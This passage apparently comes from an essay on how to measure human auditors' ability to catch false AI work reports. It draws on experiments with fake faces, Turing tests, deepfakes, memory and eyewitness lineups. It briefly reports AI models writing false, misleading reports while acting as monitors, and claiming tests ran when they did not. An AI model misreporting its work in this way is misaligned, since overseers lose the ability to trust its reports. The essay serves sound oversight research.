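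This also partly answers the complaint that free report has no false-alarm rate. For any fault that the testers planted, the rate is the share of honest reports in which the auditor claimed to find that fault, and testers can calculate it without showing the auditor a list. They have to fall back on counting false marks per report only for other problems that an auditor might raise.

Some of those marks will turn out to be correct. In Bowman's audit, one of the benign models had written a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. In another exercise, Anthropic's reviewers found concerning behavior in all four models meant to serve as a normal baseline. Testers who count every unplanned finding as a false alarm would penalize auditors for noticing real problems, so someone has to check those findings. If 15 of the 60 "false" marks in the earlier example were real faults,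 the false-alarm rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.45 per job.

Independent auditors can help estimate how many unplanned faults remain. Suppose one auditor finds 12 real faults, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second auditor found half of the faults that the first one found, which suggests that the second auditor's 10 are about half of all the faults, so the total is around 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about 4. This is probably an underestimate, because both auditors are likely to miss a well-hidden fault.

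A harder problem is that a miss in free report has several possible causes. The auditor may have skipped the line, believed it, or doubted it and said nothing. Koriat and Goldsmith's design, which tests people twice, offers a way to separate these causes. After collecting the free report, experimenters can ask directly whether the tests ran and how sure the auditor is. An auditor who then answers "probably not" had the evidence available but hadn't used it or hadn't spoken up. This works properly only once per auditor, because anyone who has heard the question will look for missing test runs in every later report.

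## Do the formats measure the same ability?

Researchers disagree about whether the formats measure one ability or several. Some think an auditor has a single sensitivity to a given kind of misbehavior, which each format measures differently. If so, testers could run the cheapest format, compute d′ and use it to work out how the auditor would score in the other formats. Others think that picking the worse of two reports takes different skills from judging one report alone, in which case testers could learn little from a high forced-choice score about what the auditor would catch unaided.

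An intermediate position is that the conversion formulas may give the wrong numbers, but the best auditors in one format remain the best in another. An employer could then use the scores to choose between two auditors, but not to predict how many false reports either would stop.

The obvious way to find out whether two formats measure the same ability is to run both on the same material, but few researchers have done so. The experiments described here used generated faces, deepfake videos, chatbots posing as people, memory tests and tests of a brain-damaged patient's vision. They are evidence about whether results can generally be converted from one format to another. None tested whether people can catch an AI system sabotaging or misreporting its work, so they are only indirect evidence about auditing.

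### Fake faces, singly and in pairs

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people on 80 photographs of real faces and 80 faces made by the image generator StyleGAN3. Half of the participants saw one face at a time and answered "real" or "not real". This is the yes/no format, though Gray and colleagues call it forced choice. The other half saw a real and a generated face side by side and picked the generated one. The faces in each pair appeared to match in gender and ethnicity.

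Some participants were super-recognizers, who score far above average on tests of face recognition. The rest were ordinary volunteers or people recruited online. Separate groups first had about five minutes of training, which pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on practice faces.

Untrained people recruited online flagged 31% of the fakes when they saw faces one at a time and chose correctly in 42% of pairs. The two figures measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that comparing faces helped. The 31% is a hit rate, which doesn't count responses to the real faces. The 42% is the share of all choices that were correct, and guessing would give 50%.

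The participants' d′ was −0.49 for single faces and −0.32 for pairs. A negative d′ means that they found the generated faces more convincing than the photographs. Their mean d′ and mean criterion (0.34) on single faces imply that they flagged about 46% of the real faces as generated and were right about 41% of the time overall. Seeing the faces in pairs barely changed their accuracy.

The next table shows the same calculation for every group. The second and third columns are approximate because they are calculated from group means. The third uses the standard conversion, Φ(d′/√2).

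| Group | Fakes flagged singly | Single faces correct (calculated) | Pairs correct (predicted) | Pairs correct (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited online, untrained | 31% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Ordinary volunteers, untrained | 30% | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| Recruited online, trained | 51% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 64% | 70% | 64% |

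In each group, accuracy in pairs was within about four points of accuracy on single faces. The trained super-recognizers had a d′ of 0.74 on single faces, which predicts 70% in pairs, but they scored 64%. For the two untrained ordinary groups, the formula predicts lower accuracy in pairs than on single faces, because if a fake usually looks more real than a photograph, comparing them directly should lead people to pick the photograph as the fake even more often. These groups did slightly better than predicted.

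People may examine each face less carefully when two are on the screen. This would explain both results, because it would move d′ towards zero from either side. d′ did move towards zero in all three groups whose d′ on single faces was far from zero (from −0.49 to −0.32, from −0.47 to −0.31 and from 0.74 to 0.58). The response times also fit this explanation, since trained super-recognizers typically spent 4.3 seconds on a single face and 4.9 seconds on a pair, or under 2.5 seconds per face.

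However, different people took the two tests, and chance differences between the groups could have produced each of these shifts. Testers would need about 240 people in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the trained super-recognizers'. They would need fewer if the same people took both tests.

The ranking of the groups is much clearer. Untrained super-recognizers beat the people recruited online by about 0.5 in d′ in both formats, and trained ones beat them by 0.8 on single faces and 0.7 in pairs. This supports the middle position, since the same group does better in both formats even though the conversion is doubtful.

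The two formats gave less similar estimates of how much the training helped. Among people recruited online, training raised the hit rate on single faces by 20 points but accuracy on pairs by only 6. The group means suggest that more than half of the 20-point gain came from a lower criterion, meaning that trained participants were more willing to call any face fake. That willingness doesn't improve accuracy on pairs.

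### Turing tests with one partner or two

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. Some versions give the judge one partner, which makes the test a yes/no task with the AI as the target. Others use paired forced choice, in which the judge talks to a person and an AI at the same time and must say which is which.

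*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared tests with one partner and tests with two, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Judges with one partner recognized the AI 68% of the time, while judges with two were right 93% of the time. When the researchers told the model to pose as a human, with typos, slang and personal stories, the figures were 44% and 71%. Each condition had 29 to 41 judges, and both differences were statistically significant.

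Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the dual chat is critical to exposing the AI. Their experiment can't establish this because the arrangements differed in many other ways. Judges had two minutes to chat with one partner but five minutes to chat with two. Only the dual-chat judges had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and only they could earn a bonus for a correct answer, which doubled their pay. The human partner could earn the same bonus and was trying to help the judge.

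Another problem is that the 68% is a hit rate, not an accuracy. Every partner in the single chats was an AI, although the judges didn't know this, so no false alarms could occur. A judge who called every partner a machine would have scored 100% with one partner and 50% with two.

The predicted dual-chat score depends on how often these judges would have mistaken a real person for an AI. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) provides one estimate of this rate. Judges in its single-partner test mistook 33% of real people for AIs. The table shows the scores that the standard conversion predicts at that rate and at a lower one.

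| | Ordinary model | Model told to pose as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI recognized, one partner | 68% | 44% |
| Predicted with two partners, if 33% false alarms | 74% | 58% |
| Predicted with two partners, if 10% false alarms | 89% | 79% |
| Actual, two partners | 93% | 71% |

If the false-alarm rate was 33%, judges with two partners did much better than the conversion predicts, possibly because of the extra time, money and help. If it was 10%, the conversion accounts for both results to within sampling error, and the judges' sensitivity may have stayed the same. The experiment is therefore compatible with both views of the formats.

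Jones and Bergen ran both versions with a five-minute limit, so their results allow a somewhat cleaner comparison. In the single-partner test, judges recognized ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 78% of the time and mistook real people for AI 33% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2, which predicts 80% correct with two partners. In the two-partner test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges compared ELIZA with a real person and were right 77% of the time. Judges recruited from the same website as those in the single-partner test were right 73% of the time, but that figure comes from only 73 games and is compatible with the predicted 80%.

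So the conversion works reasonably well for ELIZA, although the format appears to make no difference in the raw figures (78% and 77%). The two tests were not identical, however. In the later one, participants played eight rounds, switched between judging and being judged, and had to divide the five minutes between two conversations. Rahimov and colleagues think the judges' modest success against such a crude program shows that this setup was poor, with no bonus or quiz to keep judges attentive. But judges in the single-partner test had about as much trouble with ELIZA, so the pairing is unlikely to be the cause.

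Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect judges to do better with two partners. The judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of with an idea of how people talk, and the judge knows that exactly one partner is a machine. Judges still did worse than chance against GPT-4.5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, when it was instructed to act like a shy young person who uses internet slang. They picked it as the human in 73% of games and so were right in only 27%, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9. As with the generated faces, people responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a direct comparison doesn't correct a mistaken idea of what a fake looks like.

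Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 36% of games. The persona instructions lowered judges' accuracy by 37 points, from 64% to 27%. In the experiment by Rahimov and colleagues, telling the model to pose as human lowered accuracy by 24 points with one partner and 22 with two, about as much as the dual chat raised it. Even slight differences between targets can therefore easily spoil a comparison of formats.

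Giving judges more time may also matter. Rahimov and colleagues cite two earlier tests with a human and a machine partner. In one, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time when chats had no time limit. In the other, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten sessions, which lasted about seven minutes each.

### Deepfake videos

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, with 15,016 participants, most of whom found the researchers' website on their own. In one experiment, participants saw a deepfake, a video in which software had altered a person's face, next to the original and picked the fake. In the other, they saw one video at a time and used a slider to say how confident they were that it was real or fake.

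Visitors who judged at least ten single videos were right 72% of the time. If they had no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", they would be expected to identify the fake in about 80% of pairs. In the pairs experiment, for half of the pairs, more than 83% of participants identified the fake, so the result for a typical pair was close to the prediction.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two experiments used different videos. Each fake in the pairs also appeared beside its own original, so viewers could see which feature to examine. In one pair, for example, the software had given a man a mustache that he didn't have in the original.

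The single-video experiment also shows how yes/no answers can change while ability stays the same. Paid participants correctly identified 57% of the fakes and 75% of the real videos, so they tended to answer "real". *Is this real?* found the same tendency with still images of faces. As Groh and colleagues' participants went through their 20 videos, they became more likely to call any video a fake. By the end they were about 18% better at catching fakes and 18% worse at recognizing real videos, and their overall accuracy hadn't detectably improved.

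In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 200 people rated single videos on a five-point scale. On two sets of videos, individuals were right 74% and 78% of the time, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85. By the area theorem, the same people should pick the fake in 82% and 85% of pairs, but the study did not test this.

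### One deepfake, two questions

Converting scores between pairs and single verdicts is hard, and converting scores from free report is harder. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an experiment in which about 1,100 people in the UK watched five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five authentic clips, while the others saw four authentic clips and one high-quality deepfake.

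Afterwards, some participants answered an open question about whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said they had noticed something, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only authentic clips. By this measure, people showed no ability to detect the deepfake, and the sample was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about six points from seeing it.

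A third group learned in advance that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and then had to say which. Among people who named just one clip, 39.3% were right, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. If their answers are treated as a forced choice among five, their d′ was about 0.7. Only 21.6% of the whole group named the fake and nothing else, but this figure isn't comparable with the 20% guessing rate because 45% of the group named several clips, and Lewis and colleagues counted all of those answers as failures.

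The strict scoring also makes the task harder than an ordinary yes/no test. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges single videos correctly 65% of the time would get five in a row right only about 12% of the time. The 21.6% result is therefore better than it first appears.

The value of 0.7 is probably too high for the whole group, since people who named one clip may have been more perceptive than those who named several. Still, some participants could evidently tell the fake from the authentic clips when they had to look for it, although answers to the open question showed no sign of this. The same sensitivity may still underlie both answers, but the result shows that it can be useless to someone who isn't looking for a fake, and no formula based on d′ can predict whether a person will think to look.

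### How well conversion works for memory

Memory researchers have tested the conversion more carefully than anyone studying fakes. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words. In the yes/no test, they see one word at a time and say whether it was on the list. In the forced-choice test, they see a studied word beside a new one and pick the studied word. People reliably do better with pairs, but researchers disagree about whether the size of the gain matches what the conversion predicts.

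The √2 formula is a poor standard for judging this, since memory data rarely fit its equal-width assumption. Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, use a conversion that allows for unequal widths. It implies

accuracy in pairs = Φ(d/√(1 + s²))

Here d is the distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations of the evidence from targets, and s is the slope of the ROC curve plotted in z-scores. If the two evidence curves are equally wide, s is 1 and the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2).

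Auditor C's AUC was 0.76 or 0.66 depending on the assumed widths, and the predicted accuracy in pairs changes with it. A tester who used the simple formula to predict 76% and then observed 66% might conclude that C is unusually bad at comparing reports, when only the assumption about width was wrong.

Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, blamed the traditional theory for a different reason. They found that it distorted estimates of accuracy and that two factors were needed to describe people's responses. In the model they favored, these were a feeling that a word is familiar and a definite memory of having studied it. Once they allowed for both, accuracy no longer differed between the formats.

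Jang and colleagues report that Smith and Duncan objected in 2004 that predicting the percentage correct is too easy a test, because many combinations of familiarity and recollection lead to the same percentage. Smith and Duncan instead estimated each person's abilities separately from the two formats and checked whether the estimates matched. Sensitivity in the yes/no test accounted for 66% of the variation in sensitivity in forced choice, a correlation of about 0.8. Yes/no estimates of the supposed ability to recollect accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the forced-choice estimates.

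The correlation of 0.8 is good evidence that people who do well in one format also do well in the other, but weaker evidence for the underlying theory. Jang and colleagues used simulations to show that this kind of comparison favors the least flexible model, even if another model produced the data. They therefore fitted each model to both formats at once and penalized flexibility. The best model placed all the evidence on a single scale, with distributions of unequal width. This result is the strongest support from memory research for the one-ability view.

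*Recognition receiver operating characteristic asymmetry* reached the opposite conclusion using a task in which people had to find the one new item among three. If the extra width comes from noisier evidence for studied items, more noise should make the task harder, because some studied items will seem new. If it comes from recollection, more recollection should make the task easier, because people can rule out the items they clearly remember. Two experiments supported the second prediction.

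An auditor who finds proof that the tests never ran, such as a log with no test command, can judge the report false without comparing it to another. A comparison helps much more when the auditor has only a vague impression. If some false reports contain such proof and others leave only a vague impression, no single number will convert scores from one format to the other.

Two experiments on aging that gave the same people both kinds of test also found a mismatch. In *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases in False Recognition*, 64 younger and older adults had a significantly higher d′ on the forced-choice test than on the yes/no test. *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences in mnemonic discrimination in older adults* found the same with 172 people, though the size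 of the advantage seemed to depend on which test they took first.

The mismatch was modest. Younger adults in the larger experiment recognized 80% of the studied items and wrongly accepted 35% of the new ones, so they were right about 73% of the time. If each forced choice involved two items, the standard formula predicts that they would score 81% on the forced-choice test, and they scored 84%. The formula therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Older adults trailed younger ones by about the same amount in both formats, so the format again did not change which group did better.

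The paper on the smaller experiment suggests that people may use different strategies in the two tests. A person shown only a new item that closely resembles a studied one may need to recall the original to reject it, while a person shown both may only need to notice which is more familiar. Auditors' strategies could also differ between formats if judging a single report requires them to imagine what an honest one would look like.

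Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) give the broadest defense of signal detection theory in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*. They tested five basic properties of the theory in separate experiments, including the assumption that the evidence for one item is independent of the evidence for another, and concluded that the theory has a strong empirical foundation for memory. They also showed how forced-choice, ranking and yes/no judgments are connected, which makes it possible to reconstruct a yes/no ROC curve without yes/no answers. If the same held for auditing, testers could have people rank reports by how suspicious they seem and derive the whole curve from the rankings.

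### Choosing correctly without seeing

Blindsight is an extreme example of a gap between formats. Damage to the brain's main visual area can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients say they see nothing there, yet do better than chance when they have to choose between alternatives. They would seem to lack this ability if they were only asked what they saw.

A less dramatic explanation, from signal detection theory, is that a patient with very faint vision might say "no" out of caution, as healthy people do with a very dim light. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in *Blindsight and visual awareness* with a patient who was blind in half of his visual field. His criterion differed significantly between yes/no and forced-choice detection, so caution can account for at least part of such a gap.

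In 1997, the same two researchers measured a patient's sensitivity separately from his criterion, using the same stimulus in both formats. His sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice, so his criterion doesn't account for the whole difference between formats. Healthy participants didn't show this difference in sensitivity, which suggests that converting scores between formats works for normal vision but fails for at least one kind of damaged vision. The interpretation is still contested, and the essay *Blinded by Blindsight* leans towards the view that blindsight is just a degraded form of conscious vision.

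A result from one patient with brain damage disproves the idea that the formats must agree once testers have removed the effect of caution, but it can't show that healthy auditors have hidden knowledge of false reports. The result also suggests a check for an auditor who picks the false report in 76% of pairs but never flags one seen alone. Testers can show the auditor single reports, half of them false, and ask them to flag the half that seem more suspicious. If both formats measure the same sensitivity, the auditor should flag about 69% of the false reports and 31% of the honest ones, and caution explains why they flagged none before. If they flag both kinds equally often, they can use the evidence only when they have something to compare it with, and telling them to be less cautious won't help.

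## Does comparing candidates help? Evidence from eyewitness lineups

Police can show a witness a suspect alone or alongside other people. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 70% of the more than 375 wrongful convictions that DNA tests have exposed in the United States, according to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023). Researchers have therefore compared these formats in experiments with thousands of people. The experiments test memory for faces, so they are only indirect evidence about auditing, but they help show whether comparing candidates improves people's judgment or just changes how they answer.

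### Three ways to show a suspect

A showup uses the yes/no format. The witness sees one person, often minutes after the crime, and says whether that person is the culprit. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees photographs of the suspect and usually five fillers together. The fillers resemble the suspect, and the police know they are innocent. A sequential lineup shows the same photographs one at a time, and the witness says "yes" or "no" to each. The original version ends at the first "yes".

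A lineup differs from a forced-choice task because the suspect may be innocent and the witness may pick nobody. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes a lineup as a combination of detection (whether the culprit is present) and identification (which person is the culprit). In the simplest model, the witness finds the face that best matches their memory of the culprit and picks it only if the match is strong enough. A cautious witness may therefore pick nobody even when the best match is the culprit.

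Most experiments show participants a video of a crime and then a lineup that includes either the culprit or an innocent suspect in the culprit's place. The hit rate is the share of culprit-present lineups in which the witness picks the culprit. The false-alarm rate is the share of culprit-absent lineups in which the witness picks the innocent suspect. Picks of fillers, the other people in the lineup, don't count towards either rate, because the police would never charge a filler. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) gives an example in which witnesses who see a culprit-absent lineup pick the innocent suspect 6% of the time and a filler 30% of the time. The false-alarm rate is 6%, although 36% of the witnesses make a mistake.

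### The case for one face at a time

In 1985, Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup, in which witnesses see one face at a time and have to judge each against their memory. They thought that witnesses who see all the faces together tend to pick the one that looks most like the culprit. There is always a best match, even when the culprit is absent, so an innocent suspect who resembles the culprit is at risk of being picked.

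Their experiment seemed to confirm this.

| Format | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces together | 57% | 42% | 1.4 |
| One face at a time | 50% | 17% | 2.9 |

The last column is the diagnosticity ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If half of all suspects are guilty, the ratio equals the odds that an identified suspect is guilty. Odds of 1.4 to 1 mean a 58% chance of guilt, and odds of 2.9 to 1 mean a 75% chance. Both figures are low because Lindsay and Wells used an innocent suspect who closely resembled the culprit.

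Many later studies and two meta-analyses also found a higher ratio for sequential lineups, and these findings influenced police practice. By 2013, 30% of more than 15,000 US law enforcement agencies had retrained their officers to show faces one at a time, either always or as an option.

### A ratio that rewards caution

The diagnosticity ratio rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. For example, Auditors A and C have the same d′, but A's ratio is 2.2 (69% hits divided by 31% false alarms), while C, who is more cautious, has a ratio of 4.4 (31% divided by 7%).

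Real people show the same pattern. In 2025, Ayala, Smith and Wells published an experiment in which 6,230 people saw a simulated crime from 10 to 210 feet away, looked at a lineup, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The next table uses their counts for lineups that showed the faces together, as reported in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025). The experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so the third column assumes that an innocent suspect would receive a sixth of all picks from lineups without the culprit.

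| Picks counted | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 6.8% | 9 |
| Confidence of 70 or more | 46% | 2.1% | 22 |
| Confidence of 90 or more | 30% | 0.65% | 46 |

The ratio increases fivefold, although every row describes the same witnesses with the same memories. A lineup procedure that only made witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone would look like a great improvement by this measure.

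However, caution can't fully explain Lindsay and Wells's result. The usual formula for d′ gives about 0.4 for witnesses who saw the faces together and 0.95 for those who saw them one at a time. The formula is rough for lineups because it leaves out the fillers, but Wixted and Mickes, who favor showing the faces together, recommend it for studies that report only one pair of rates. The innocent suspect's close resemblance to the culprit may explain the difference. Comparing faces draws attention to whatever makes one of them distinctive, and here the innocent suspect shared distinctive features with the culprit.

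### How ROC curves changed the verdict

In 2012, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted first compared the two formats using ROC curves, which they built from witnesses' confidence ratings. In a fair six-person lineup, only about one in six witnesses would pick an innocent suspect even if every witness picked someone, so the curve can't extend past a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Researchers therefore compare the areas under two curves up to the same false-alarm rate.

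Wixted and Mickes use invented data to show how the curves and the diagnosticity ratio can disagree. In their example, the ratio is 8.0 when witnesses see one face at a time and 7.3 when they see the faces together. But at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, witnesses identify about 30% of the culprits when they see one face at a time and 35% when they see the faces together. Police who wanted few false alarms would do better to show the faces together and ask witnesses to be more certain before identifying anyone.

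One of the three experiments by Mickes, Flowe and Wixted found a significant advantage for showing faces together, and the other two found nonsignificant differences in the same direction. Later ROC studies found either the same advantage or no significant difference. In 2014, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed ROC analysis as a promising step. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, which had encouraged sequential lineups since 2006, dropped its preference in 2016, and the Department of Justice told federal agencies in 2017 that they could use either format.

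Witnesses in laboratory experiments know that nobody will go to prison, so a study with the Houston Police Department tested 348 real witnesses to robberies, most of which involved a weapon. The officers who ran the lineups didn't know which face was the suspect's, and they always showed every face, even after a witness said "yes" to one.

| Witness's answer | Faces together | One face at a time |
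|---|---|---|
| Suspect, with high confidence | 49 | 22 |
| Suspect, with less confidence | 19 | 24 |
| Filler | 48 | 56 |
| Nobody | 71 | 59 |

Witnesses picked the suspect in 36% of simultaneous lineups and 29% of sequential ones. They picked a filler in 26% of simultaneous lineups and 35% of sequential ones. Nobody knows which suspects were guilty, but the filler picks can be used to estimate how many suspect picks were wrong. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers, so witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler. They picked fillers 104 times, or about 21 times for each of the five fillers in a lineup. So probably no more than about 21 of the 114 suspect picks were mistakes. The same reasoning gives about 3 mistakes among the 71 high-confidence picks.

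The researchers fitted a full signal detection model built on the same idea. It estimated a d′ of 2.93 when witnesses saw the faces together and 2.03 when they saw them one at a time, a statistically significant difference. It also implied that only 35% of the lineups had a guilty suspect. In their 2025 review, Wixted and Mickes tested the method on the data from Ayala, Smith and Wells, without the information about which lineups included the culprit. The model estimated that the culprit was in 45% of the simultaneous lineups and 60% of the sequential ones. The true figures were 50% and 61%.

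Critics have argued that innocent suspects in Houston may have stood out from the fillers, for example by matching the witness's description better, which would make the estimates too favorable to the witnesses. The researchers had already given 48 people the descriptions and found that they could pick out the suspects no better than chance. In 2025, Wixted and Mickes also adjusted the model to allow for innocent suspects seeming more familiar than fillers, but this didn't improve its fit. Neither check is conclusive. Some witnesses may have seen the suspect's photograph on social media, which a test using only the descriptions couldn't detect, and 348 witnesses are few for a model that is also used to estimate how many suspects were guilty.

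The laboratory data don't have this weakness, because the experimenters knew who was guilty. When witnesses saw the faces together, they picked 64% of the culprits and an estimated 6.8% of the innocent suspects. When they saw one face at a time, the figures were 56% and 7.0%. The model's d′ was 1.96 for faces together and 1.69 for one at a time, which would predict about 92% and 88% correct in paired forced choice. Showing the faces together therefore had a modest advantage.

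### Different curves from identical memories

A higher ROC curve doesn't prove that witnesses remember or perceive more. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* (Rotello and Chen, 2016) shows this by simulating witnesses with equally good memory (d′ = 1.5) in simultaneous and sequential lineups. In the simultaneous lineup, the witness picked the best match if it exceeded a cutoff. In the sequential lineup, the witness picked the first face that exceeded the cutoff, and the procedure ended there.

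The table shows what happens in the two formats as the cutoff falls, based on formulas from Kaesler and colleagues. The calculations use six faces and a d′ of 1.5, and the cutoff is in standard deviations above the average innocent face.

| Cutoff | Innocent suspects picked, either format | Culprits picked, faces together | Culprits picked, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 30% | 29% |
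| 1.5 | 6% | 45% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| None | 17% | 61% | 17% |

Simultaneous and sequential lineups perform almost equally when the witness uses a strict cutoff for saying "yes". With a lax cutoff, a witness in a sequential lineup often says "yes" to a filler who appears before the culprit, and so never sees the culprit. A witness who says "yes" to everything always picks the first face, which is the culprit's only one time in six. The sequential ROC curve therefore rises and then falls as the cutoff loosens. When Rotello and Chen let the witness continue after a "yes" and counted the strongest match as the final choice, the sequential curve became identical to the simultaneous one.

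Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of discriminability. Empirical discriminability is how well a procedure sorts guilty from innocent suspects, which the area under the curve measures. Underlying discriminability is how far apart guilty and innocent suspects' faces lie in the witness's memory, and estimating it requires a model that accounts for the procedure's rules.

Kaesler and colleagues built such a model for lineups that end at the first "yes". They applied it to 22 older studies, a new experiment of their own and eight more recent studies. The table also includes the two studies in which witnesses always saw every face.

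| Data | People | Ends at first "yes"? | d′, faces together | d′, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 older studies | 3,871 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Kaesler and colleagues' experiment | 589 | Yes | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Eight later studies | 6,453 | Yes | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Houston | 348 | No | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| Ayala, Smith and Wells | 6,230 | No | 1.96 | 1.69 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. Averaged over all 10,913 people in those rows, the advantage of showing faces together was only 0.09. In the older studies and the new experiment, witnesses set a stricter cutoff when they saw one face at a time, so the sequential lineup made them more cautious, as Lindsay and Wells intended, but the eight later studies didn't show this.

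The significant differences come from sequential lineups that show every face, which is odd because the stopping rule can't explain them. Kaesler and colleagues suggest a reason in their discussion of British lineups, where witnesses watch the whole series twice. Witnesses who must see every face before deciding have more new faces to keep in mind than those who can stop at the first "yes", and these faces may interfere with their memory of the culprit.

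Wixted and Mickes argue that police should prefer a lineup procedure that identifies more culprits at every false-alarm rate, whether it improves memory or just avoids an awkward rule. An employer can use the same reasoning to choose how auditors should work. But better performance doesn't tell a researcher whether auditors notice more when they can compare reports, because the difference in performance may come entirely from the rules of the test.

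### Does comparison help, or do fillers absorb errors?

Wixted and Mickes's diagnostic feature-detection theory, proposed in 2014, holds that comparing candidates helps witnesses. Suppose the culprit had a dark beard. In a showup, where the witness sees only one person, the witness may identify an innocent man because he has a dark beard. In a lineup where everyone has one, the witness can see that the beard doesn't help and concentrate on features that differ, such as the eyes. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025) uses this example to explain why lineups usually beat showups, though its own experiment didn't find that advantage.

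Wells and colleagues offer a different explanation, known as filler siphoning. In a showup, a witness who makes a mistaken identification can only pick the suspect, but in a six-person lineup the mistaken pick will usually fall on a filler. Fillers also draw some picks away from guilty suspects, but fewer, because a guilty suspect matches the witness's memory better. On this account, witnesses are no better at recognizing the culprit in a lineup, and innocent suspects are safer only because fillers absorb some of the mistaken picks.

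*The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation in a computer model with 10,000 simulated witnesses per setting. When the innocent suspect and the fillers shared 30% of the culprit's features, one face alone and lineups of 3, 6 and 12 all had the same ROC curve. When they shared 75%, lineups did better than one face alone, but 12 faces did no better than 3. Extra fillers raised the curve in unfair lineups, where the innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did. Overall, the fillers' effect was too small to match results from real experiments.

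Smith, Wells and colleagues had already proposed a version of the theory in which the cutoff varies from witness to witness, which can hurt showups more than lineups. Wixted and Mickes repeated their simulation with a d′ of 1.4 and included sequential lineups. The three formats had almost the same curve until the standard deviation of the cutoff reached 2.0, when showing the faces together did better than showups and sequential lineups. That standard deviation is large, greater than the distance between the average guilty and the average innocent face. Still, both sides now have a theory that predicts showing the faces together will work at least as well as the alternatives.

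An experiment by Colloff and Wixted in 2020, which Kaesler and colleagues describe, comes closest to separating the two explanations. One group of witnesses saw only the suspect, while another saw the suspect with five fillers but could answer only about the suspect. The fillers couldn't draw mistaken choices away from the suspect, because witnesses couldn't pick them. Even so, witnesses who saw the fillers were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. This is good evidence that comparison can improve a yes/no judgment.

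How comparison helps is less certain. *Lineup fairness* (2019) found that accuracy generally rose when more facial features varied between the people in the lineup, as the theory predicts. But Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, found no evidence of the proposed process in where people looked. They edited photographs so that all six people in a lineup had the same eyes, nose or mouth, and tracked the gaze of 100 students. If witnesses discount shared features by ignoring them, the students should have looked more at the features that differed. They didn't, and those who looked more at these features were no more accurate. Witnesses might still discount a shared feature after looking at it. Every lineup also included the culprit, and the students had to choose someone, so the experiment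 couldn't show whether comparison protects innocent suspects.

### Warnings and "not sure" answers

Police guidelines say to warn witnesses that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup. Menne and colleagues report that this warning reduces guessing, and so reduces false identifications. *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* (2023) notes that guessing increases when the instructions imply that the culprit is present. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* (2024) reports that a stronger warning, that the culprit is unlikely to be in the lineup, also reduces guessing without changing how often witnesses recognize the culprit.

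These studies use a model in which a witness either recognizes the culprit or may guess, and one guess in six lands on the suspect. Suppose half of all witnesses recognize the culprit, and a warning cuts guessing among the others from 60% to 30%. The model then predicts that correct identifications fall only slightly, from 55% to 52.5%. If no witness can tell that the culprit is absent, false identifications of an innocent suspect fall by half, from 10% to 5%.

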